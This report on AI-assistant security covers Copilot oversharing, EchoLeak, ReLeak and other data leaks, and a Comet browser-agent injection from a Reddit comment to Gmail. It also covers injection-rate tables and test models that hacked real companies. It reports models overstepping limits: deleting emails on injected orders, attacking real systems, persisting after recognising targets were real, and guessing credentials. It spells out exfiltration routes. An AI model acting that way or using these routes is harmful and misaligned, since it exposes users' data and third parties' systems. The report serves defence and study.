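When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's context. It searches the employee's mailbox, files in OneDrive (Microsoft's online storage), shared SharePoint sites, and chats in Teams, Microsoft's messaging program (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). One question can draw on all of these, so the employee doesn't need to know where a file is, or even that it exists.

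Microsoft automatically builds a search index for the whole organization and one for each user. The index matches meanings as well as words. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email praising a vendor's design work also looks for words such as "elated" and "excited".

The search runs with the permissions of the person who asked. Microsoft says that Copilot shows only organizational data this person has permission to view, and that customers are responsible for setting those permissions correctly. Two employees who ask the same question can therefore get different answers. But Copilot can search everything an employee has permission to open, and the employee has usually opened only a small part of it.

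### Files that everyone could already open

Suppose a personnel manager saved a salary spreadsheet years ago on a SharePoint site open to all staff, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to browse that site. A salesperson now asks Copilot what regional managers earn, and the answer quotes the spreadsheet. The permission check worked correctly, since the salesperson already had access to the file, and no attacker or bug was involved.

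Microsoft lists common causes of such oversharing, including sharing links, groups that contain every employee, and "broken inheritance", where a folder no longer follows the permissions of its site. The problem appeared soon after Microsoft introduced Copilot in March 2023. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) reports that Copilot was even better than Delve, an older Microsoft search tool, at finding files that organizations would have preferred to keep restricted.

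Most measurements of oversharing come from companies that sell tools to fix it. Bastion's *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails* reports that Concentric AI, a data security company, analyzed more than 550 million records and classed 16% of business-critical data as overshared, an average of 802,000 files per organization. This is the most relevant of these measurements because it concerns permissions, though it depends on Concentric's judgment of who needs each file.

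Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* reports Concentric's finding that Copilot accessed nearly three million sensitive records per organization in the first half of 2025, with just over 3,000 user interactions per organization. That is almost 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, so "accessed" can hardly mean that a person saw each record in an answer. Employees may also have been meant to have access to many of the records. The data came from Concentric's own customers (TechRadar, 2025), who may not be typical.

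Surveys suggest that some of this exposure has had consequences. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, found that nearly one in three organizations using AI there had experienced an AI-driven data exposure, sometimes involving personnel records. HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 93% of the IT leaders surveyed considered their rules for managing this data ready for AI, so most of those who reported an exposure must have been among them. CoreView, which also sells management software, reports in *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing SharePoint data, which is a measure of worry rather than of leaks.

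### EchoLeak

With oversharing, the data usually stays inside the company. EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, showed how it could get out. The flaw has the official number CVE-2025-32711. The data moved in four steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. The email entered the mailbox, which Copilot searches along with the company's private files.
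2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. The search returned the outsider's email, and its text entered the same context as internal data.
3. The model followed the instructions and wrote an answer that included an image. The image's web address contained private data from the context.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image in order to display the answer. The request passed through a Microsoft service to the attacker's server, which recorded the address and the data in it.

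Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own. An administrator checking its list of tools would have found no obvious way to send data out. Data could leave through the program that displayed the answer, which contacted a server when the model wrote its address. An assistant that can only read and answer can therefore still complete the lethal trifecta.

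Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, but the employee did have to ask Copilot something that made the search return the email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which makes the attack sound more automatic than Ravia's account does. The attacker could take only what was in the model's context, such as the earlier conversation and the documents the search had retrieved. That is much less than everything the employee could open, though the attacker could instruct the model to pick out the most sensitive part.

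Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found more problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company told Goldman that no customers had been affected. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

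Reddy and Gujral overstate how new EchoLeak was when they say that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before it. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an earlier flaw that allowed the theft of a Microsoft 365 Copilot user's emails, which its author had reported to Microsoft in early 2024. Willison notes in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that several other assistants had also leaked data through displayed images. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at the hostile material, or could take only very limited data.

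### What companies can switch off

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) described two kinds of defense. Some, such as filters for hostile text and markers that identify outside text for the model, only make an attack less likely to succeed. Others block a particular result whatever the model writes. Microsoft had blocked data theft through displayed images after an earlier report, and had taken similar steps against certain untrusted links. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

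Customers can add restrictions of their own, and each of them leaves a gap.

| Control | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity labels with a blocking policy | Use of labeled files and emails in answers | Anything without a label |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Company-wide search of chosen SharePoint sites | Sites that nobody thought to choose |
| Exclusion of outside mail | Use of emails from other organizations | Hostile text that arrives by another route |

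A company can set a policy that stops Copilot from using files and emails with a particular sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential", although their titles may still appear among an answer's sources. Microsoft says the policy covers emails sent since 1 January 2025 and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but not calendar invitations. The policy would have limited the data an attacker could steal through EchoLeak, but it would not have closed the route by which data left.

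The policy also depends on Microsoft's code working correctly. In January 2026, Microsoft learned that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labeled confidential from users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, even where a policy prohibited this. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, reports that Microsoft fixed the error and said nobody had seen information they weren't already authorized to see. A notice on a support page for NHS England, part of Britain's health service, attributed the problem to a code error. The NHS said the emails had remained visible only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed. The bug was therefore less serious than a leak to outsiders, but it disabled the extra protection customers had set up for their most sensitive mail.

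Microsoft first responded to oversharing with Restricted SharePoint Search, which let administrators list up to 100 sites that company-wide search could use. Microsoft stopped new customers from adopting it in July 2026 and will retire it by the end of January 2027, according to Directions on Microsoft (2024). With its replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, administrators choose which sites to hide, so a forgotten site now stays in company-wide search instead of being left out. The change makes Copilot more useful, because 100 sites is very few for a large company. But Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that hiding sites can make answers inaccurate or incomplete. Correcting the permissions themselves avoids this problem for people who need the files, but it takes much longer.

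Blocking Copilot from processing external emails is the most direct defense against EchoLeak, because the attacker's email never enters the context. Microsoft began a public preview of this control in June 2026. It is off by default, and Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) now lists general release for June 2027, two years after EchoLeak was disclosed.

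Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which a block on external email stopped Copilot from finding a message from Google. The block also applied to mail received before the company switched it on, so the same question could get a different answer afterward. Mail from a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 account counted as external too. Many employees need Copilot most for mail from customers and suppliers, so the article suggests applying the block only to likely targets such as executives. It proposes doing this through administrative units, which are groups of accounts, but according to Microsoft's documentation, policies for Copilot do not support them.

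The control identifies outside mail by the sender's domain. If an employee forwards a customer's message to a colleague, the copy presumably counts as internal, even if it contains hostile text.

### The same fault in 2026

Researchers found several more leaks in Microsoft's workplace assistants in 2026. The attacker's text reached the assistants in different ways, but in most cases the data again leaked when software loaded a URL the model had written.

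In May, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a leak in Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks with the employee's permissions. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes the leak to the automatic approval of certain messages. The agent could email the user's own inbox without asking, presumably because Microsoft considered this harmless. But such a message could contain an external image, which loaded when the user opened it. Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the image request could carry a OneDrive download link that worked without a login. The attacker could then download the whole file, which would have been too large to fit in a web address.

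A month later, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a flaw that an attacker could exploit if an employee clicked one link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained the attacker's request to Copilot's company search. Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. This can be enough to do harm, since some services put login codes in the subject line. Excluding outside mail would not have stopped the attack, because the instructions came from the link. Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that Microsoft has fixed the flaw. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Varonis called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click.

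The closest repeat of EchoLeak came from the same research team, which now belongs to the network security company Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026 it disclosed three flaws under the name ReLeak. Each attack again began with an outside email that Copilot processed during a normal request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways for the data to leave:

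- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing search service fetched the image.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and a Microsoft background service visited the link.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data out directly, although Microsoft had designed the environment for such programs to have no outside network access.

Checking the displayed answer is not enough to prevent leaks through the document route because, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the background service could send the data even after the conversation had ended. A browser rule about images does not affect a service that reads saved files, so Microsoft has to check every component that might open an address the model wrote.

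Cato's researchers say "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They are right about the underlying design, since a stranger's email could still direct what Copilot did with private files. Copilot had also gained the ability to write files and run code, and each gave data a new way to leave. But Microsoft repaired the ReLeak flaws faster than EchoLeak, which took five months. The researchers reported them between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft had repaired all three by 15 November. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would need a clearer separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, which designs that restrict data flow aim to provide.

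Nobody has reported a real data theft through EchoLeak or ReLeak. The evidence that none occurred is stronger for EchoLeak, because Microsoft runs the service and said that customers were unaffected. For ReLeak, Cato says only that it knows of no affected customers.

Other companies' assistants have had the same fault. Checkmarx, a security company, found that both Copilot Chat and Google Gemini could leak data through image requests. An attack called ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the feature look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the researchers reported success in every repeated test. The request came from the assistant's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have had no record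 of it, in which case only the vendor's logs could show that data had left.

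## Comet and browser agents that use the owner's logins

ShadowLeak could reach a mailbox because the user had connected ChatGPT to Gmail. A browser agent needs no such connection because it can open any site where the user is already logged in, which may include mail, a bank, shops and an employer's systems.

### How a browser agent works

A browser agent runs in the same loop as other agents, but its tools imitate what a person does on a web page. The host gives the model either the page's text and structure or a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as clicking a button, typing into a field or opening an address. Anthropic began testing a browser extension of this kind, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025. It builds on a broader feature called Computer Use. Jeffrey explains in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* that Computer Use takes screenshots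 and controls the mouse. An agent with that ability can operate any program on the screen, including the browser.

People use browser agents largely because many systems have no connector. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* mentions internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, which the agent operates with the user's existing logins. The agent can therefore reach every site where the browser is logged in, whatever the task. Stein found that general-purpose tools of this kind make up a growing share of downloads.

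Browsing also makes prompt injection more likely to cause harm. Anthropic gave two reasons in November 2025: any page, embedded document or advertisement can carry hostile text, and the agent can take many kinds of action if that text misleads it.

### Checking a delivery date

Suppose a user wants to know when a parcel will arrive. The shop could offer a tool that takes an order number, checks that the order belongs to this customer, and returns the delivery status. A browser agent could instead open the shop's website and read the status there.

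| | Order-status tool | Browser with the user's logins |
|---|---|---|
| Data at the shop | One order's status and delivery date | All past orders, addresses, phone number and part of the saved card number |
| Data elsewhere | None | Mail, bank, medical and work sites with an active login |
| Possible changes | None | Buying goods, changing the address, sending mail, posting in public |
| Outside text the model reads | The shop's status message | Reviews, advertisements and anything else on the pages it opens |
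| Exit channels | None beyond the answer itself | Any form, message or web address |

Both give the same answer. But the shop has to build the tool, and the tool can't handle the next request, which may be to return the parcel or find a cheaper product. The browser agent can attempt all of these without any support from the site's owner.

### From a Reddit comment to a Gmail inbox

Comet is a browser with a built-in assistant, made by the AI search company Perplexity. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed how a comment on one website could lead Comet's assistant to data in the user's other accounts. Their test, described in *Agentic Browser Security*, began with a comment on the discussion site Reddit. The comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.

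The user opened the page and clicked Comet's summarize button. Comet passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the hidden instructions. The agent read the user's email address from their Perplexity account page. It then requested a one-time login code from Perplexity, using a variant of the site's address that counted as a separate domain, so the existing login did not interfere. Perplexity emailed the code. The agent opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted both the code and the email address in a reply to the Reddit comment, which allowed the attacker to take over the Perplexity account.

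The user only had to click the button. One tool supplied all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The attacker didn't need a website or server, because Reddit delivered the instructions and published the stolen data.

Brave's researchers say the same method could reach bank accounts, company systems and cloud storage. That is plausible because the agent had the user's full privileges on every logged-in site, but their test exposed only an email address and a login code. They report no success rate. Brave was developing its own browsing assistant, Leo, so it had a competing interest.

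### Why the same-origin policy did not help

Browsers have long kept websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a domain and a port, so Reddit and Gmail have different origins. If a user has both open, the browser does not let code from the Reddit page read the Gmail page. A site can permit exceptions through cross-origin resource sharing, but Gmail would have no reason to permit one for Reddit.

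The same-origin policy restricts what a page's scripts can read. In the Comet test, the agent opened Gmail as the user would have, and the email's text entered the model's context, which already held the Reddit comment. The agent then typed the code from the email into Reddit's reply box. No script from Reddit read anything in Gmail, so the policy did not block the transfer.

A browser lets a person copy text from one tab and paste it into another because the person decides what to copy. Comet's agent moved data between sites in much the same way, but a stranger's comment had influenced what it copied. Gmail still received an ordinary request with a valid session cookie, and Reddit received an ordinary reply. Chaikin and Sahib call the traditional protections "effectively useless" against this attack. This is true of the agent's own actions, but the same-origin policy still stops hostile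 code on one page from reading another site's page directly.

### Perplexity's repairs

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first repair, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was fixed, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further tests showed that Perplexity had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. Chaikin and Sahib do not say what the repairs changed.

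They recommend that a browser mark page content as untrusted when sending it to the model. Because marking alone isn't enough, they also want the browser to treat every proposed action as potentially unsafe and check it independently against the user's request. Finally, they recommend requiring the user's confirmation for sensitive steps and keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing.

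In the later *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Brave researcher Sahib says that several further disclosures showed the weakness was industry-wide, not limited to Perplexity. Sahib also says that OpenAI adopted some of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

### Published success rates, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed injection rates for browser agents. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents after the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, Google published no injection results, and Meta tested agent tasks but not browsers. The following figures therefore cover only Anthropic's products and come from Anthropic's own tests.

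| Published | Model | Test | Without the added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in the first Chrome pilot | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 again | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
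| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

In one of the first tests, which Anthropic published when it launched the pilot, Claude read an email faked to look like it came from an employer, with instructions to delete the user's messages for security reasons. According to Jeffrey, Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers. Willison (2025) called even the reduced rate of 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate". That rate applied to an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend.

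The rates in the table don't fall steadily because the tests changed. The rate for Opus 4.5 with its November safeguards rose from 1.4% to 16.7% when it faced stronger attacks. The two tests also used somewhat different settings, but the stronger attacks probably explain most of the increase. Anthropic had retired the older test because its newest models resisted every attack in it, even without the extra safeguards. Comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5 on the stronger attacks gives better evidence of progress, since both models faced the same test.

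Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the two safeguards. Probes (small detectors) examine each page or email for hostile instructions before the model acts on it. A classifier then compares the model's next action with what the user asked for and blocks it if the two don't match. The classifier resembles the independent check that Brave had proposed. With both safeguards on, no attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. With both off, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.6%) succeeded, in ten of the 110 scenarios. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, succeeded only 0.28% of the time without safeguards.

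Most of Fable 5.1's failures came from older Claude models, to which Anthropic's classifiers for hacking and biology hand over some requests. This happened in about 16% of attempts, which account for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly 12% of those attempts succeeded, compared with less than 1% of the rest. The classifiers, themselves a safeguard, thus increased the risk from these attacks, although the probes and the action check then stopped them.

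The test's rates could be too low because Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models, without adapting them to Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker can succeed much more often. In the same system card's coding test, a better-trained attack program raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 without probes from 9% to 57% on the same 40 scenarios.

Anthropic tested agents that operate a whole computer with an attack program optimized on the test cases themselves, allowing 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, one in each of two scenarios. Earlier models did much worse. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without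 safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A benchmark by the security company Gray Swan allows some comparison between developers. It covers graphical computer use, coding and other tools, and gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best rival model, and 24% to 53% against most of the others. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in graphical computer use, where attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models tested.

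### What 1% means for a user and for an attacker

If a hostile page succeeds 1% of the time, a user whose agent visits one such page a year has a 1% risk that year, which may seem acceptable for a tool that saves hours of work. But an attacker who shows the same text to 10,000 agents can expect about 100 successes, and may not care whose accounts are affected. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

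With repeated prompt injection attempts on one target, the chance of at least one success rises more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 in which one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and at least one of 100 in 63%. Independent attempts would give 38% (1 − 0.953¹⁰) for ten and more than 99% for 100. Targets evidently vary in how well they resist attack, with some withstanding almost every attempt and others failing after a few.

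This helps a user in situations where the model is robust, but an attacker can look for situations where it is weak. Anyone can subscribe to the product, try hundreds of wordings on a test account, and send out only one that works. Anthropic describes the worst case, in which the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes it. Results vary between sessions, so few attacks would be that reliable. But the average success rate across a developer's collection of attacks is a poor guide to the success rate of one that an attacker has selected by testing.

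If none of 1,100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The ten attempts within each scenario resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. In the stronger test that Anthropic published with the general release of Claude in Chrome, 0.3% of attacks on Claude Fable 5 got past the probes and the classifier. Anthropic checked these by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

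### Personal details that the task does not need

A browser agent can also disclose too much on a legitimate website. Suppose a user gives it a long email thread and asks it to book a restaurant table. The thread mentions that a guest is recovering from surgery, and the agent writes this in the form's box for special requests, although the booking needs only a time, a name and the number of guests.

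*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of mistake. It tests data minimization, meaning that an agent uses a potentially sensitive detail only if the task requires it. The agents carry out realistic tasks from start to finish in simulated web environments. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models tended to use sensitive information unnecessarily, even with no attacker involved. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the leaks. Zharmagambetov argues that such tests are more realistic than asking a model questions about privacy, since a model that answers correctly may still paste sensitive text into a form.

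Those models are now old, but later work suggests that instructions still have limits. *GapLeak* (November 2026) studies agents that lack information they need to finish a task. An agent may look for the missing information in sources the user did not authorize. If a website also gives manipulated guidance, the agent can disclose what it has collected. Unlike AgentDAM, this involves an attacker, but the agent first searches those sources because it is trying to complete the task.

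In *GapLeak*, telling the agent to follow least privilege only partly reduced disclosure, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Disclosure continued because the instruction narrows what the agent is authorized to use, but the agent can still access the more sensitive sources. The same objection applies to AirGapAgent, an earlier design in which a second model filters the user's data before the agent sees it. The filter controls what the agent receives at the start, but the agent may still be able to open the mailbox in another tab.

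### Logged-out browsing, site lists and separate profiles

The most reliable way to limit what a browser agent can access is to run it in a logged-out browser. Comet's agent would then have found Gmail's login page instead of the user's mail, whether or not the model recognized the attack. This setup suits research, price comparison and summaries of public pages. The agent can still leak anything the user puts in the request, and it can't check on a parcel unless the shop lets visitors track orders by number.

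Site lists let the agent keep the user's logins but restrict which sites it can visit. From the start, Claude for Chrome blocked financial sites, adult content and pirated material by default, and users could set permissions for individual sites. Business administrators can now limit the extension to approved domains. A list containing only Reddit would have stopped the Comet attack, but adding Gmail would have allowed the crucial steps. Blocking bank sites also protects accounts less than it seems to if the agent can read the mailbox that receives the banks' login codes and password-reset links. The list therefore has to fit the task, because a permanent list of every site the user might need eventually grows too broad to restrict much.

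A separate browser profile, which has its own cookies, is a practical compromise for recurring tasks. If the user logs in only to the shop in that profile, the agent can check the parcel but has no session for the mailbox or the bank. It can still see old orders and may be able to buy things. The user also has to avoid logging in to the shop with a Google account, because this usually leaves the profile logged in to Google, and so to Gmail.

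Browsers can ask users to confirm the actions that agents are still able to take. Chaikin and Sahib say a browser should always ask the user right before it sends an email, regardless of what the agent has planned. A similar prompt before the Reddit reply would have shown the user an email address and a login code, and the user would probably have noticed that the agent was doing more than summarizing. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic required approval for purchases, publishing and sharing sensitive data. But frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, and agents can also leak data through steps that look harmless, such as opening a web address or typing into a search box.

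Claude in Chrome now approves actions automatically when its classifier classifies them as safe, though users can switch back to manual approval. The classifier checks navigation and typing as well as obvious publishing actions, so it covers some ways of leaking data that a list of sensitive steps would miss. It may have more difficulty with the restaurant booking, because the user asked the agent to fill in the form. The published injection tests do not measure disclosure through actions the user requested.

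## Test environments that reached real systems

Developers also give agents tools during tests, often before they know how a new model behaves and with some of its safeguards switched off. A mistake in the setup can expose the data of people unconnected to the test. In 2026 four large AI companies disclosed that this had happened with their models.

### Mock tools, isolated machines and live networks

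Test environments differ mainly in what their tools act on. If the tools are simulated, "send email" only adds an entry to a list in the test program's memory, and all the data are invented. On an isolated machine, the agent uses real software, such as a web server or a database, but should not be able to reach anything outside the test over the network. With live internet access, the agent can contact any public system.

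AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, uses only simulated tools. Co-authors Beurer-Kellner and Fischer later carried out the WhatsApp demonstration. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. Normally the agent reads the file and transfers the money. In the attack version, the file also contains a prompt injection, such as an order to send money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which produces 629 attack cases.

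| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office mail, calendar and files | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack chat | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, ordinary code checks the invented data to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. AgentDojo therefore measures both safety and usefulness, and an agent that refuses everything scores badly. Every model and defense faces the same cases, so the benchmark is good for comparing them. Successful attacks harm nobody.

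AgentDojo is much less useful for predicting what will happen in deployment. Its results depend on the strength of the attacks, as in Anthropic's browser tests. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute wrote new attacks that raised the success rate against one Claude model from 11% to 81%. The mock tools also have no real credentials or servers behind them, so AgentDojo can't reveal an overly broad token or a flaw like the one in HashiCorp's server. The agent is also limited to 74 functions. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the ability to run code or reach the internet gives a model many more unintended ways to solve a task. Testers have to give an agent real software to find out what it does with that freedom.

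### Irregular's hacking exercises

Irregular, an Israeli company, assesses models for AI developers before release. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee get sensitive data out of a company's production database. Developers turn off the filters that would block such requests in a product to measure what the model can do.

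The instructions from Anthropic and OpenAI said that the models had no internet access, but the test machines could reach the public internet, so the models did not have to break out of anything. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also mentions a misconfiguration but traces it to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Sabin's *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (2026) cites a source who said the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures for tests that typically have internet access. That would explain why nobody noticed the open connection, since Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests.

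The open connection became dangerous because a company Irregular had invented for one scenario had the same name as a real domain. Irregular normally checks for this, but the domain was little known and the check missed it. The instructions listed the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and in most runs the model stayed there. In a few, it had trouble with the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. Anthropic's instructions had not limited where the model could look for the flag.

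### What the models reached

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth case. OpenAI (2026) reported one affected website. Meta confirmed that one company was affected. Mann names the model in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and cites a person who said it had changed the company's internal systems. Google confirmed that three companies were affected.

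| Model | Route to a real system | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Made its own target unreachable by mistake, then looked elsewhere | Administrator access to a machine, further credentials, one person's details | Used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real company with a nearly identical name | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Knew the company was real and continued |
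| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a hostile software package meant for the fictional company | A security company's credentials and live database | Called it a simulation and continued until the session timed out |
| Anthropic research model | Test target shut down after 24 hours | Files and cloud accounts of unrelated organizations on the same network | Recognized a real company and stopped |
| OpenAI model | Fictional name matched a real domain | Credentials for running the website | OpenAI does not say |
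| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Security flaw in a company's systems | Internal systems, which it changed | Not clear from Meta's statement |
| Google's Gemini | Fictional name matched a real company's | Protected systems at three companies | Stopped each time, according to Google |

In the most damaging incident that Anthropic describes, one of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, read chat histories and deleted a user account. Mythos 5 affected the most systems, since 15 outside machines installed its package in the hour or so before the public registry removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, so ordinary programmers were probably unaffected.

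Counting the cases does not give the number of victims. Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same domain, and Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com" that other AI agents had probably left. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three cases involved a different scenario.

According to Irregular, such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six affected runs amount to about one in 23,500. But Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a typical release, and at a rate of one in 10,000, 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. The rate also varied widely between exercises, with four of Anthropic's six affected runs coming from the same one.

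### Whether the models knew the targets were real

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The later assessment retracts much of this argument.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 considered that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to other copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had said it saw such signs in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic now attributes the model's behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favored whatever let the task continue.

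Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it had agreed to take part, because it was reachable and had the right name. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the run with small changes to the text the model saw. Without changes, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading. An explicit ban in the user's instructions reduced the rate to zero.

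The research model stopped, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model realized what was happening, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* quotes Google's security engineering chief, Heather Adkins, as saying that the model had guessed credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test" and then stopped. Stopping limited the harm, but the model had already logged in by then. According to Sabin, the model guessed passwords in one case, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* says that Google compared this to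 a bug bounty, in which researchers report security flaws to the companies affected. The comparison is generous, because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, which is better but still not safe.

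### Who found out, and when

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its tests had left their isolated environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests the same day and had identified the three cases by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organizations it managed to contact had not noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April.

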